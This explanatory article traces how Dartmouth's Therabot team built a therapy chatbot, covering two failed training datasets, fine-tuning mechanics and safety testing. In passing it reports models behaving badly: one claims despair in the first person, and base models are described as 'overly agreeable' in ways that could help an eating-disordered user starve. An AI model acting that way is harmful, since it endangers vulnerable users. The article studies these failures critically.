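# How Nicholas Jacobson's team built Therabot and what they learned from its training data

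## Therabot, its makers and how a chatbot learns from examples

Therabot is a smartphone chatbot that provides talking therapy by text. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire have been developing it since 2019 under the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson. Like ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. In March 2025 the team published a randomized trial of Therabot, the first of any generative AI therapy chatbot, according to Dartmouth.

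The team had abandoned two earlier versions, one trained on conversations from online peer-support forums and the other on recorded psychotherapy. Each reproduced the faults of its training data. A third version, trained on dialogues the team wrote itself, behaved well enough to try on patients. Jacobson concludes that the early failures came from the data, not the models. How well the evidence supports him depends partly on how a language model learns from examples and partly on who has told this history and when.

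### The makers and the shortage of therapists

Jacobson is an associate professor of biomedical data science, psychiatry and computer science who trained as a clinician and also writes software. In graduate school he built Mood Triggers, an app for tracking anxiety and depression that had about 50,000 installs in a year. He began work on Therabot in 2019 with Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist who treats patients at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center. Heinz is first author on the trial paper, and Jacobson is senior author. According to Jacobson, more than 100 people spent about 100,000 hours on the project over six years.

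Jacobson's team built Therabot because of the shortage of therapists. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. Valley News (2026) cites a survey of psychologists in which nearly half had no openings for new patients and more than a third accepted no health insurance. Jacobson told The Daily Beast, in *The Strange, Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*, that he did not expect a chatbot ever to replace clinicians and that his standard was whether it was better than nothing.

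Dominic Candido, a psychologist who has practiced for 35 years and was not involved in the project, told Valley News that he thinks a helper who is always available can make people dependent. For that reason, he makes himself unavailable between sessions except in emergencies.

### Scripted replies and generated ones

When work on Therabot began, most mental health chatbots were rule-based. Their developers wrote every reply in advance, along with the conditions that triggered it, and users moved through the resulting tree. Jacobson, who had worked on such programs, compares them to a cable company's telephone menu. The early ones had users pick from a list of options. *More than a chatbot*, a 2025 paper on digital therapies, describes a later kind that let users type freely and matched patterns in their text, but still answered with prewritten replies. Wysa, a commercial app, similarly interpreted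 what users typed and then sent responses that clinicians had approved.

This design is safer in one respect, because the program can only produce sentences that someone has vetted. But its developers have to foresee every conversation. If a man writes that he has not slept since his brother moved into the spare room, he will get the branch for insomnia or the branch for family conflict, whichever the program matches, and probably nothing that connects the two.

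A generative chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far instead of choosing from a stock of prewritten ones, so it can respond to the brother and the sleeplessness together. This also means that nobody reads the reply before the user does. As Heinz told Dartmouth, "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

Jacobson and Heinz chose the generative design about three years before ChatGPT made it familiar. Jacobson told The Daily Beast that he chose it because the experience is more human-like, and he expected most chatbots to be generative within a decade. People with depression or anxiety often have other conditions too, and the team wanted Therabot to handle those as well, which would have required an enormous decision tree in a scripted chatbot. But with a generative design, the developers could not write the chatbot's replies themselves. They had to influence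 the replies through the examples it learned from, so finding the right examples became a large part of the work.

### Fine-tuning

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Given a passage of text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers of a specialized chatbot usually start with a base model, which a company or institute has already trained on general text, much of it from the internet. A base model can continue almost any text fluently, but it has not been trained specifically to write like a therapist.

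The quickest remedy is prompting, in which the developer places a written instruction, such as "act as a therapist", before the conversation without changing the model's weights. A developer can also supply a library of documents. Software then picks the passages closest in meaning to the user's message and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Jacobson told Stephanie Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast CrisisTalk, that prompting is the most common approach and probably the least effective at producing evidence-based replies, though he cited no direct comparison. His own team uses fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training a base model further on chosen examples.

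Each training example pairs a conversation up to some point with the reply that came next in the record. Suppose a user writes that she has been feeling nervous and overwhelmed, and the recorded reply begins "Let's take a step back". The training program runs the user's message through the model and notes the probability that the model assigns to the first recorded token, "Let's". It then appends that token to the text, notes the probability of the following one, and continues to the end of the reply. From these probabilities it computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

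L = − Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

The sum runs over all the tokens of the recorded reply. If a reply has only three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product of these, 0.01, is the chance that the model would produce that exact reply by itself. The loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 in natural logarithms. The training program then calculates which way to move each adjustable weight to lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. If after many such steps the three probabilities have risen to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.2 and the loss is about 1.6.

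The loss falls when the recorded reply becomes more probable, whether that reply was wise, useless or cruel, because nothing in the formula refers to the patient. The model also learns habits in the proportions in which they appear in the data. Suppose seven in ten recorded replies to a certain kind of message offer sympathy and three in ten change the subject. A model that changes the subject 30% of the time will then have a lower average loss than one that always offers sympathy. (If q is the share of one kind of reply in the data and p is the probability the model gives it, the average loss −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) is smallest when p equals q.) Since the model learns to imitate the recorded replies, its own replies are helpful only if those were.

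This is a sound mechanism for Jacobson's conclusion, but it does not prove him right about Therabot. The loss is calculated only on the conversations in the training data, and real users write other things. How well a model applies a pattern to an unfamiliar message depends heavily on what the base model had already learned. A model built on a weak base might learn to phrase its replies like a good therapist and still lose track of the conversation after a few exchanges.

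The base models changed over the life of the project. For the trial, the team used Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and Meta's Llama 2, both released in 2023. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, gives their sizes as 7 billion and 70 billion weights and the fine-tuning method as quantized low-rank adaptation. This method stores the original weights in compressed form, keeps them fixed, and trains a small correction on top. For example, if the base model has a table W of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, the correction might be the product of two thin tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. The model then calculates with W + BA, and training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. This can change a model's manner considerably, but most of its command of language still comes from the base model.

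Valley News, citing Heinz, reported that the team had trained its own model "from scratch". That cannot be literally true of the trial version, given Jacobson's account of adapting open models and the review's description of the method. The team did create the training dialogues from scratch. It also still used prompting alongside fine-tuning. According to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial on the research blog The Mental Elf, the software combined a prompt, the conversation history and the user's latest message each time it called the model.

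### The therapy to imitate

The team's own dialogues drew on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talk therapy that works on present thoughts and behavior. Psychiatric News (2025) describes the dialogues as simulated CBT sessions. Jacobson illustrates the treatment with social anxiety, in which people fear and avoid social situations. In a technique clinicians call exposure, the therapist helps the patient rank the feared situations from mild to severe and face them in that order, so that the patient learns that the distress is tolerable and passes.

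A treatment with such definite steps is easy to write down. Researchers write treatment manuals, which describe each session, so that different therapists will deliver a therapy the same way in a trial. If the patients improve, the manual is a record of what their therapists were supposed to be doing. A conversation from a support forum has no such trial behind it, and even a recording of a real therapist shows only what one person did on one occasion. A trial of the therapy doesn't show whether dialogue written from the manual keeps what made the treatment work, because it tests therapists working with patients.

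### From 2019 to 2026

The order in which the team tried its three datasets is clear, but the dates when it switched between them are not. The team had reached the third by the second half of 2022.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Jacobson and Heinz begin work on Therabot. |
| 2019 to 2022 | The team trains a forum model on online peer-support conversations, then a recorded-therapy model on the text of psychotherapy training videos, and then turns to expert-written dialogues. |
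| Second half of 2022 | Jacobson describes the two failures and their replacement to The Daily Beast. OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November. |
| 2023 | Falcon and Llama 2 come out. |
| March 2025 | The journal *NEJM AI* publishes the trial. |
| November 2025 | Jacobson testifies before an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. |
| April 2026 | Dartmouth announces an innovation award for Jacobson, partly for his work on the company Therabot Labs. |
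| July 2026 | *Science* publishes an essay by Jacobson on Therabot. |
| August 2026 | Therabot is available only inside approved research studies. |

Heinz could not tell Valley News when or whether Therabot would reach the market. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*, from July 2026, describes it as in beta testing, with several trials in clinical settings finishing or about to start. Any "Therabot" that members of the public find online is a different product. A tool that analyzes chat logs for relationship problems and a subscription wellness app both use the name, but neither has any connection with Dartmouth.

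### Where the account comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the forum model and the recorded-therapy model comes from interviews with the people who built them, mainly Jacobson. The team does not appear to have published a paper on either model, and PubMed, the main index of medical research, lists none. So outsiders cannot check how the team tested the models or whether the failed replies Jacobson likes to quote were typical.

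The Daily Beast article is undated, but its details point to 2022. It dates the news of a Google engineer who believed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient to "earlier this summer", and a $20 million investment in Wysa to "this past July". Both happened in 2022. Its example of generative AI is the image generator DALL-E 2, which would have been an odd choice for a journalist once ChatGPT was out. Jacobson was therefore talking about the two failures more than two years before the trial made Therabot widely known, so he can hardly have invented them afterwards to make its success more impressive. Even in 2022, though, he presented them as the prelude to a version that worked.

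Jacobson made the case most recently in the *Science* essay "The Therabot will see you now", which he published as a finalist for a prize that the journal awards with the Chen Institute, a funder of brain research. Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine highlighted his forecast in the essay that the intervention "could lead to a regime change in the field."

The builders have also acquired a financial interest in Therabot. In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, an April 2025 podcast episode featuring Jacobson, the host described the project as having no money at stake. That had changed by April 2026. An award notice from that month, reproduced in Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026), credits Jacobson with arranging to license the technology and finding funding for Therabot Labs, LLC, which he and Heinz founded. Competitors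 can download an open base model but not the team's dialogues, so the founders stand to gain if clinics and investors believe that the data made the difference. Jacobson has held that view since at least 2022, so the company does not explain why he holds it, but the founders' stake is a reason to want evidence from people without a share in the business.

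## Two failures: forum conversations and recorded therapy

Jacobson's team gave both early versions of Therabot the same message: "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?" Neither gave a usable answer, and they failed in quite different ways. The replies Jacobson quotes are approximate. In *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Depresh Mode, he said he was paraphrasing the first reply because he did not have the transcript in front of him, and the wording varies a little between accounts.

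### The forum model

For the first version, the team collected conversations from peer-support websites, where people wrote about their depression or another illness and others in a similar position answered. This text was easy to get in large amounts, and Jacobson told Depresh Mode the team had thought enough of it would probably produce "some type of therapeutic response". He also cited research that cancer survivors with access to such forums have much better mental health than those without. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, the team hoped the model would learn the forums' supportive language.

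Jacobson did not name a study, but Qiu, Zhao and colleagues report the kind of result he described in *Get Online Support, Feel Better*. They downloaded about 468,000 posts from the American Cancer Society's Cancer Survivors Network, labeled 298 by hand as positive or negative in tone, and used these to build a classifier that was about 80% accurate. They then compared the first post in each thread with later posts by the same person. Among people who started a thread with a negative post and received at least one reply, about 75% later wrote positively. The share rose with the number of replies.

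This finding concerns the wording of posts, which is only loosely related to mental health. Qiu and colleagues also had no comparison group, because they left out threads that nobody else answered and threads whose author never posted again. The classifier counted 68.8% of all posts on the site as positive, so someone whose first post was negative might well have sounded more positive in the next one regardless of what others wrote.

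Studies that gave cancer patients questionnaires are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Participation in Online Cancer Communities on Patient Reported Outcomes* (2017), van Eenbergen, van de Poll-Franse and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies and found only marginal improvements, most statistically insignificant and some contradicted by other studies. They found "no convincing evidence" that patients who took part in online communities did better. Their review came out two years before work on Therabot began, so the research was a weaker reason for choosing forum data than Jacobson's summary suggests.

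More recent work deals with mental health forums, which are closer to what the team needed. In *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health*, Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025) surveyed 791 users of seven British forums and interviewed 52. People described largely positive effects. But the average anxiety score, which started at 10.75 on a 21-point scale, was only about 0.4 points lower at the next survey, six weeks later, and again there was no comparison group.

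The forum model answered the test message as a fellow sufferer. Jacobson said it replied that it felt depressed every day and had no energy to get out of bed, and ended with "I just want my life to be over." The Daily Beast's earlier article gave almost the same wording for that last sentence. Jacobson said this was the team's first exchange with the model. He thought the reply was worse than useless because it escalated the person's despair.

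### One reply instead of a thread

Jacobson says the models failed because they emulated the data they saw. He does not go through the steps, but one can infer them from how fine-tuning works.

People who answer posts about depression on a peer-support forum have usually been depressed themselves, and they often say so. According to *'In my experience …'*, a study of posts from two mental health forums, people commonly value such forums for the chance to share lived experience. If the replies in the training data were often first-person accounts of depression, the model will learn to produce such accounts too. Nothing in the training teaches it that a chatbot can't truthfully claim these experiences.

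The way the team split the threads into training examples may have made this worse. People who start a thread often post in it again. On the Cancer Survivors Network, nearly half of all threads contained both a reply from someone else and a later post by the person who started the thread. If the training data treated those later posts as replies, the model would have learned to respond to a depressed person as if it were that person.

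Forum conversations can help their readers and still be bad training data. Suppose ten people answer a post. Three write only about their own despair, and seven offer encouragement or advice. The person who posted can read all ten, and the three gloomy answers may even help by showing that other people feel the same way. A model that has learned these proportions gives only one reply at a time, so about three users in ten will get only despair.

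Much of the benefit that Lobban and colleagues describe also depends on forum users talking to other people. Users told them they felt understood, accepted and less ashamed of their condition. When a stranger writes that he couldn't get out of bed either, the reader learns something true about another person. The same sentence from a chatbot is false, and it gives no evidence that anyone else has been through this. Writing a post can also bring relief, and knowing that it helped someone can give the writer a sense of purpose. A forum full of unhappy messages may therefore help its users in ways that a model can't learn from the text.

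Forums also have moderators, and one of their vital tasks is to limit access to distressing content, according to *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums*, a synthesis of 102 sources. Lobban and colleagues found that where moderation was poor, some users felt overly responsible for the welfare of others. Someone who asks a chatbot for help and reads that it wants its life to be over could feel much the same responsibility for the chatbot.

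The team now trains Therabot not to talk about itself. Jacobson told CrisisTalk that this is modeled on psychologists' professional reserve. For example, if a user declares love for Therabot, it is supposed to ask why the user feels that way, without declaring any affection in return.

### The recorded-therapy model

After the forum model, Jacobson told Depresh Mode, the team decided to "go where the experts are". It turned to psychotherapy training videos, thousands of which exist to show trainee therapists how to act. This addressed a weakness of the forum data, because the people answering were now professionals trying to give therapy. The Star reports that the team hoped the model would re-create evidence-based treatment.

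Accounts of this material differ slightly. The Daily Beast called it "psychotherapy transcripts", which could mean records of ordinary sessions, while The Star described transcripts of educational footage. The Star's version is probably right, because it agrees with Jacobson's own and a language model needs the videos in written form anyway. The difference matters a little because people select or stage teaching videos to demonstrate techniques, so striking moments may be more common in them than in ordinary therapy sessions.

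This time the model answered the test message with "Mm-hmm." When the user repeated that he was depressed and wanted to know what to do, it prompted him to go on. Within three to five turns, it would trace his problems to his relationship with his mother, though he had not mentioned her. According to the Star, the model usually attributed the problems to a parent by the fifth query. Jacobson told the newspaper that the results were "kind of comical in how bad they turned out".

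The team also rated this model's replies, and Jacobson told Depresh Mode that about 1 in 10 was both personalized and acceptable. He did not say how many replies the team rated or how strict the raters were. He has given no such figure for the forum model, so readers cannot tell which of the two models did worse. The 1 in 10 is the baseline for the 9 in 10 he reports for the later version.

### A murmur in a chat window

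Jacobson again attributes these replies to imitation. A therapist who says "mm-hmm" in a session is usually also looking at the patient and perhaps nodding. The patient, who has paused in the middle of a story, takes the sound as a sign of attention and continues. A transcript omits the look and the nod but includes the "mm-hmm" as a complete turn by the therapist. In training, that turn is used as an example of a therapist's reply, just like any other.

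In a chat window, the same reply does nothing, because the user is waiting for an answer and cannot see anyone listening. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that on the cancer forum, the person who started a thread showed less improvement in tone when other people's replies averaged fewer than 11 words.

Imitation can also make a murmur more common than it was in the data. Suppose 15% of the therapists' turns are "Mm-hmm" and the rest are thousands of different sentences, each making up at most 0.1% of turns. "Mm-hmm" is then the most probable reply, even though the therapists usually said something more substantial. Software that draws replies at random according to their probabilities will produce it 15% of the time, while software that always picks the most probable reply will produce it every time. Jacobson has not said which method the team used, so the murmurs may have come partly from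 how the software chose its replies.

The remarks about mothers need a different explanation. Some schools of therapy, especially psychoanalysis, look for the origins of present troubles in childhood, and a teaching video may well include the moment when the therapist makes that connection. The therapist would have had a reason for it, perhaps something the patient said half an hour earlier. But a model often trains on only the last few exchanges before each reply, so it gets the conclusion without the evidence and learns that therapists talk about mothers after a few turns of conversation. This too is an inference, since the team has not described how much of each session the model could process.

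Human therapists also learn from these videos, but a trainee already knows how to hold a conversation, and nobody expects her to repeat what the therapist on the screen said. She can see the therapist nod, and a teacher can explain why the therapist kept quiet at that point. Later, a supervisor corrects her when she tries the technique on a patient. Fine-tuning on a transcript rewards a model for reproducing the therapist's words, which is consistent with Jacobson's remark that the models emulated their data, and the transcript mostly omits the reasons for those words.

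### Two experiments by other teams

In September 2019, the same year that work on Therabot began, researchers at Drexel University and the University of Pennsylvania started a similar experiment. Wang, Williams and colleagues (2021) described it in *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-Based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers*. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in a version with 345 million weights, the largest available to them when they began.

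Wang and colleagues started with 306 transcripts of Problem Solving Therapy, a treatment for depression and anxiety. The patients were relatives caring for people with dementia. After removing duplicates and sessions that were not part of the main therapy, they had 239 transcripts and used 179 for fine-tuning and 60 for testing. From the test sessions, they picked 308 exchanges in which the therapist responded with encouragement. They gave the caregiver's words to GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning and compared its replies with what the therapist said.

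| Measure | Therapists | GPT-2 before fine-tuning | GPT-2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without any English word | not measured | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Average length of reply, in words | 14 | 75 | 18 |
| Score for positive adjectives | 1.72 | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| Score for negative adjectives | −1.04 | 0.19 | −0.24 |

The lengths and scores cover the 177 exchanges in which both versions of the model produced words. In those exchanges, fine-tuning brought the replies close to a therapist's in length and part of the way toward a therapist's in tone. One caregiver talked about growing close to her brother while they looked after their mother. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 answered with a long, incoherent passage that switched to capital letters. After fine-tuning, it answered "Wow!" Another reply from the fine-tuned model was "Sure, sure."

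This supports Jacobson's account in one respect. The model learned the brief acknowledgements of spoken therapy much more readily than anything a patient could use, even though the therapists were following a structured treatment. The trouble with recordings is therefore not limited to talk about mothers.

But Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether a reply was clinically appropriate, which the Dartmouth raters tried to judge. They also chose moments when a short acknowledgement was often the right response. The therapist answered the story about the brother with "That's great," for example, but a person who asks what to do about depression needs more than that.

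The wordless replies, such as rows of question marks, also differ from the failures Jacobson describes, because no therapist talks like that. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 handled the fragments of ordinary speech poorly because it had learned from well-formed written sentences. They attribute the negative tone partly to the small amount of training text, less than 7 megabytes. Unlike Jacobson, they also partly blame the model's design, which they think misses what speakers intend.

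Das, Selek and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational Bots for Psychotherapy*, came closer to repeating the Dartmouth team's work because they used both kinds of data. They trained GPT-2 first on 809,646 comments from mental health communities on Reddit, and then on 1,130 transcripts of therapy training videos from a commercial library. They also trained DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 that had already been trained on 147 million Reddit conversations, on the video transcripts alone.

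The failures Das and colleagues reported were milder. When a user wrote that he had been feeling very down lately, a DialoGPT model asked whether he did anything for fun. When another described the deaths of several people close to them, it offered sympathy and asked to hear more. The three conversations printed in the paper contain no murmured replies, talk of wanting to die or blaming of mothers. But a psychiatrist and a psychologist who rated 30 samples found mostly generic advice, some of it unhealthy. In one conversation, a user who was trying to drink less said that marijuana had not really been his thing. The chatbot replied that there were plenty of safe ways to try it again if he ever wanted to.

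Preparation may explain part of the difference from Therabot. Das and colleagues removed Reddit comments of fewer than five words and took pauses out of the transcripts. They also trained their best models to tell the real reply from one drawn at random from another conversation. "Mm-hmm" fits almost any conversation, so this training may favor replies that are more specific to the one at hand. If preparation did make a difference, it could prevent the most absurd of the replies that Jacobson quotes, even with data from forums and videos, though it did not produce a competent therapist in this experiment.

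### Jacobson's diagnosis

"We just had the wrong data," Jacobson told Depresh Mode. His evidence is that his two models answered the same question differently, one with despair and the other with murmurs, and each reply resembled the text that model had learned from. If the models had simply been too weak to hold a conversation, they would probably have failed in similar ways whatever the data, perhaps with something like GPT-2's rows of question marks. The contrast is good evidence that the data shaped the manner of the replies, though a stronger base model might have made better use of the same material.

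The two sources were wrong for different reasons. The forum conversations were in writing, as the team needed, but the members were not trying to be therapists. The videos showed therapists speaking to someone in the same room. The team needed examples of a therapist answering in writing, with each answer based on a treatment, and decided to write them itself.

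## Dialogues written by the team from treatment manuals

Jacobson's team invented the conversations used to train the third version of Therabot, writing both the patient's description of a problem and Therabot's response. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that the writers imagined themselves in the chatbot's place and asked, "What do we want the system to say?"

### From manual to dialogue

According to Jacobson, the team chose treatments that had worked in randomized trials and went through their manuals chapter by chapter, keeping the techniques that could work in text. He told CrisisTalk that the training covers CBT and its "third wave" variants, newer therapies that often teach patients to accept unpleasant thoughts instead of disputing them. A patient can type out a list of feared situations and work through it later, but a breathing exercise is harder to teach in a chat because a therapist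 would want to watch the patient and correct mistakes.

A writer then invented a patient with a problem and a personality and wrote the whole conversation. A second member of the team reviewed it before it went into the training data. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the team included a board-certified psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, presumably Heinz and Jacobson. The writers also included postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates. Jacobson calls both writers and reviewers experts, but that overstates the undergraduates' expertise, so the quality of the dialogues must have depended heavily on the review.

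Inventing the patients also avoided a privacy problem. Heinz told Valley News that the team has never trained Therabot on conversations from its studies. Doing so would require every participant's consent, and someone could still identify participants even with their names removed.

One review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, contradicts this account by describing the data as "expert-curated transcripts from CBT sessions", which sounds like records of real treatment. This wording is probably a mistake, because the trial paper, as quoted by The Mental Elf, describes "expert-curated mental health dialogues", and Psychiatric News says the dialogues simulated a therapy session.

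### The test message again

The following dialogue is an illustration and does not come from the team's data. Suppose a writer is working on a chapter about behavioral activation, a CBT technique in which depressed patients resume activities that used to give them pleasure or a sense of achievement. She invents Paul, a laid-off warehouse supervisor who dislikes fuss and writes in short sentences.

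Paul begins with "I'm feeling depressed. What should I do?" Therabot replies that this sounds hard, that some things do help with depression, and that they can start one now. It asks how he spent yesterday. Paul writes that he stayed in bed until noon and then watched television. Therabot answers, "When people feel low, they often stop doing the things that used to lift their mood, and then they feel worse. What have you stopped doing?" Paul says he used to walk the dog by the river, but his sister does that now. Therabot asks whether he could take the dog out for ten minutes tomorrow, even if he doesn't feel like it, and rate his mood from 0 to 10 before and after.

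This dialogue supplies three training examples, one for each of Therabot's replies. The model learns from the first to answer the question, where the model trained on recorded therapy replied with a murmur. The third turns general advice from the manual into something Paul can do tomorrow with his own dog. Therabot doesn't claim to be depressed in any of the three.

A reviewer might still send the dialogue back, because Paul says he is depressed and Therabot never asks whether he has thought of killing himself. The reviewer might also find Paul too cooperative. Someone who has just read a chapter on a technique can easily invent a patient it suits. Many real patients would answer that they can't face the dog either. If the dialogues contain few such refusals, the model has few examples to learn from for when a user refuses.

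### The scale of the work

Jacobson's figures of more than 100 people and 100,000 hours come to roughly 1,000 hours per person, or 50 years of full-time work in total. It is uncertain how much of that time was spent writing. On Depresh Mode, Jacobson said the hours were spent creating the dialogues, but on CrisisTalk he gave the same figure for developing Therabot as a whole. A notice for one of his talks, Stanford's *Generative AI for Psychotherapy* (2026), describes the 100,000 hours as "expert clinical supervision and refinement", which is very unlikely to be true of the hours the undergraduates worked.

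The number of dialogues is also unclear from Jacobson's interviews. If the team spent half the hours on dialogues, it would have produced 5,000 at ten hours per dialogue, including review and revision, or 25,000 at two hours.

The missing count matters because another group that wanted to repeat the work would need to know how many good dialogues are enough. Jacobson says the quality of the data was far more important than the quantity. "So our secret sauce is ultimately the data," he told Dartmouth's medical alumni magazine in Vitals' *Can Apps Help Solve the Mental Health Crisis?* (fall 2024).

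The Star reports that drafting the scenarios and responses took three years. Jacobson attributed this to the range of problems a therapist has to be ready for. "There are a lot of things people experience," he said, in remarks that the Geisel School of Medicine reproduced.

### Several problems at once

Jacobson wanted Therabot to treat connected problems together. His usual example is a person who drinks at parties to ease social anxiety. He told Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that older digital programs have to deal with one problem and then the other.

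A program for anxiety might send this person to a party as an exposure exercise without asking about alcohol. If he has three beers first, he may conclude that the beer made the party bearable, instead of learning that he could bear it without drinking. A program for alcohol might tell him to stop drinking without giving him another way to cope with parties. A therapist who knew about both problems could suggest that he go to a small gathering for a short time and not drink.

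Jacobson told Depresh Mode that the training data contain many complex cases as well as material on single disorders. But the writers could not cover every combination. Fifteen common problems form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, even before the writers vary the severity or the patient's personality. For most combinations, the model has to put together what it learned from separate dialogues, so the base model's general ability probably matters a good deal.

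### Help before a full assessment

Psychologists often interview a new patient for three to six hours before they begin treatment, Jacobson told Depresh Mode. They draw up a list of problems and consider which diagnoses might explain them. His team tried making users wait for help in this way, but it proved "completely unacceptable" because users had to answer many questions and got nothing back. Therabot therefore starts working on whatever problem the user brings.

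Jacobson gave no numbers for these complaints, but people abandon mental health apps quickly. Hepburn cites research in which only 4% of people who downloaded one were still using it 15 days later. Participants in the later trial of Therabot spent an average of about six hours with the chatbot over the whole study, according to Psychiatric News, so a six-hour assessment would have used up all of that time.

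Dominic Candido, the psychologist outside the project who spoke to Valley News, thinks good therapy has to begin with what he calls conceptualization, working out who the patient is before deciding what to do. A patient may arrive with panic disorder, social anxiety, recurrent depression and an avoidant personality all at once. To sort these out, Candido relies partly on behavior and emotional reactions that he has learned to read over the years. "The app can hear what you're saying, but can't listen to what you're thinking," he said. But he called Therabot's basis in CBT "terrific".

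Therabot can offer help early and still take into account what the user says later, because the software sends the model the conversation history with each new message. An answer in the tenth exchange can change the advice in the eleventh. Candido's point about missing cues is harder to answer, because more written dialogue won't give the model access to a patient's facial expressions.

The way the dialogues were written may even make his first worry more serious. The writer knows that Paul is depressed, and not grieving or drinking heavily, because she made him up. Her replies can be right for him even if a stranger couldn't tell that from what he has typed. A model trained on them could learn to recommend the walk before it has grounds to, much as the recorded-therapy model may have learned to bring up mothers. A reviewer who read the conversation without any notes on the patient would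 be better able to notice this.

### Nine replies in ten

Around the middle of 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, the team rated replies from a model trained on dialogues the team had written. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that about 9 in 10 replies were personalized and evidence-based, compared with the 1 in 10 he reported for the recorded-therapy model. He calls the 2022 model tiny by today's standards.

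The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Jacobson described the earlier replies as "personalized and acceptable" and did not say whether the raters used the same criteria for both. The raters were members of his team, and he did not say how many replies they read or where the test messages came from. If the test messages resembled the invented patients' messages, the model would have done better on them than on messages from real users. Even so, lenient rating alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 90%.

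For a patient, 90% is still a poor rate. If each reply has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all the replies in a conversation of 20 are acceptable is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

At the 2022 rate, about one reply in ten would be unacceptable. A conversation with 20 replies would contain two unacceptable ones on average, and only about 12% of such conversations would contain none. For 90% of them to contain none, the model would need an acceptable-response rate of about 99.5%. Participants in the later trial sent an average of 260 messages each, so at the 2022 rate they would have received an average of about 26 unacceptable replies each.

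In practice the errors are probably not independent. A model may handle ordinary worries well but fail repeatedly on a subject that the dialogues barely cover. More than 12% of conversations would then be free of bad replies, but the other conversations would each contain more of them. That could be worse if the neglected subjects are the dangerous ones. An unacceptable reply may also just be vague, and the 90% figure does not measure how many of the other 10% could have hurt someone.

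### Two years of safety work

According to Hepburn, the team spent two of its five years of development on safety, including work on a separate model for detecting crises. The writing took three years, and the team also built two models that failed, so the writing and the safety work must have overlapped. This fits the team's process of looking for harmful replies, writing new training data for each gap it found, and testing the model again.

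Requests for help losing weight illustrate such a gap. Many people who ask would benefit from ordinary advice about food and exercise, which is plentiful in a base model's training data. But the same advice can harm someone who is already underweight or has an eating disorder. Heinz told Valley News that the underlying models can be "overly agreeable", and a model that goes along with this person's request will help them starve.

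To close the gap, the team would write dialogues in which Therabot asks about the user's weight and eating, then responds to the answers. Some should involve people with good medical reasons to lose weight, or the model may learn to treat every mention of dieting as a symptom. The next round of tests would then have to include both these users and users whose dieting is a symptom.

This kind of testing finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. If 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful, testers who read 3,000 randomly chosen replies still have about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). They can improve the odds by concentrating on risky subjects, but only on those they think of.

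Staff therefore also read Therabot's messages during the trial. The Star reports that they read them before the messages reached users, while The Mental Elf, drawing on the trial paper, says they read them afterwards. The Mental Elf is almost certainly right, because Hepburn describes staff contacting participants to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. If staff had checked the messages beforehand, those replies would not have reached participants.

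### Conversations in a crisis

The team also had to decide what Therabot should do when a user talks about suicide. Some developers bypass the language model at that point. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a system by Vossen and colleagues that, when it detects such a subject, sends prewritten replies with crisis line details instead of using ChatGPT.

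Jacobson chose to let Therabot keep talking with people in crisis, and much of its training data consists of dialogues in which it tries to help someone through one. He told CrisisTalk that people willing to talk to the chatbot may refuse every other kind of help, and that he would rather not take away the one they accept.

The separate detection model estimates the risk in the user's messages. It is supposed to distinguish a plan to die soon from thoughts of death without intending to act on them, and it also looks for signs of self-harm, violence toward others, and dangerous drug use or eating behavior. When it raises an alarm, a flashing red button in the app lets the user contact emergency services or a crisis line. The software pages the research team at the same time, and someone calls or texts the user. The user can ignore the button and the team and keep talking to the chatbot.

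In June 2025, Hepburn gave other chatbots a sentence from a sample Therabot conversation, in which the user feels overwhelmed and has "thoughts of not wanting to be here". ChatGPT and Claude gave the number of a crisis line and asked a follow-up question, while Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot gave crisis line information without inviting the user to say more. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, did not show its usual warning, apparently because the sentence contained none of the words that trigger it. This was one informal test, but it illustrates why a list of forbidden words is a weak way to detect a crisis.

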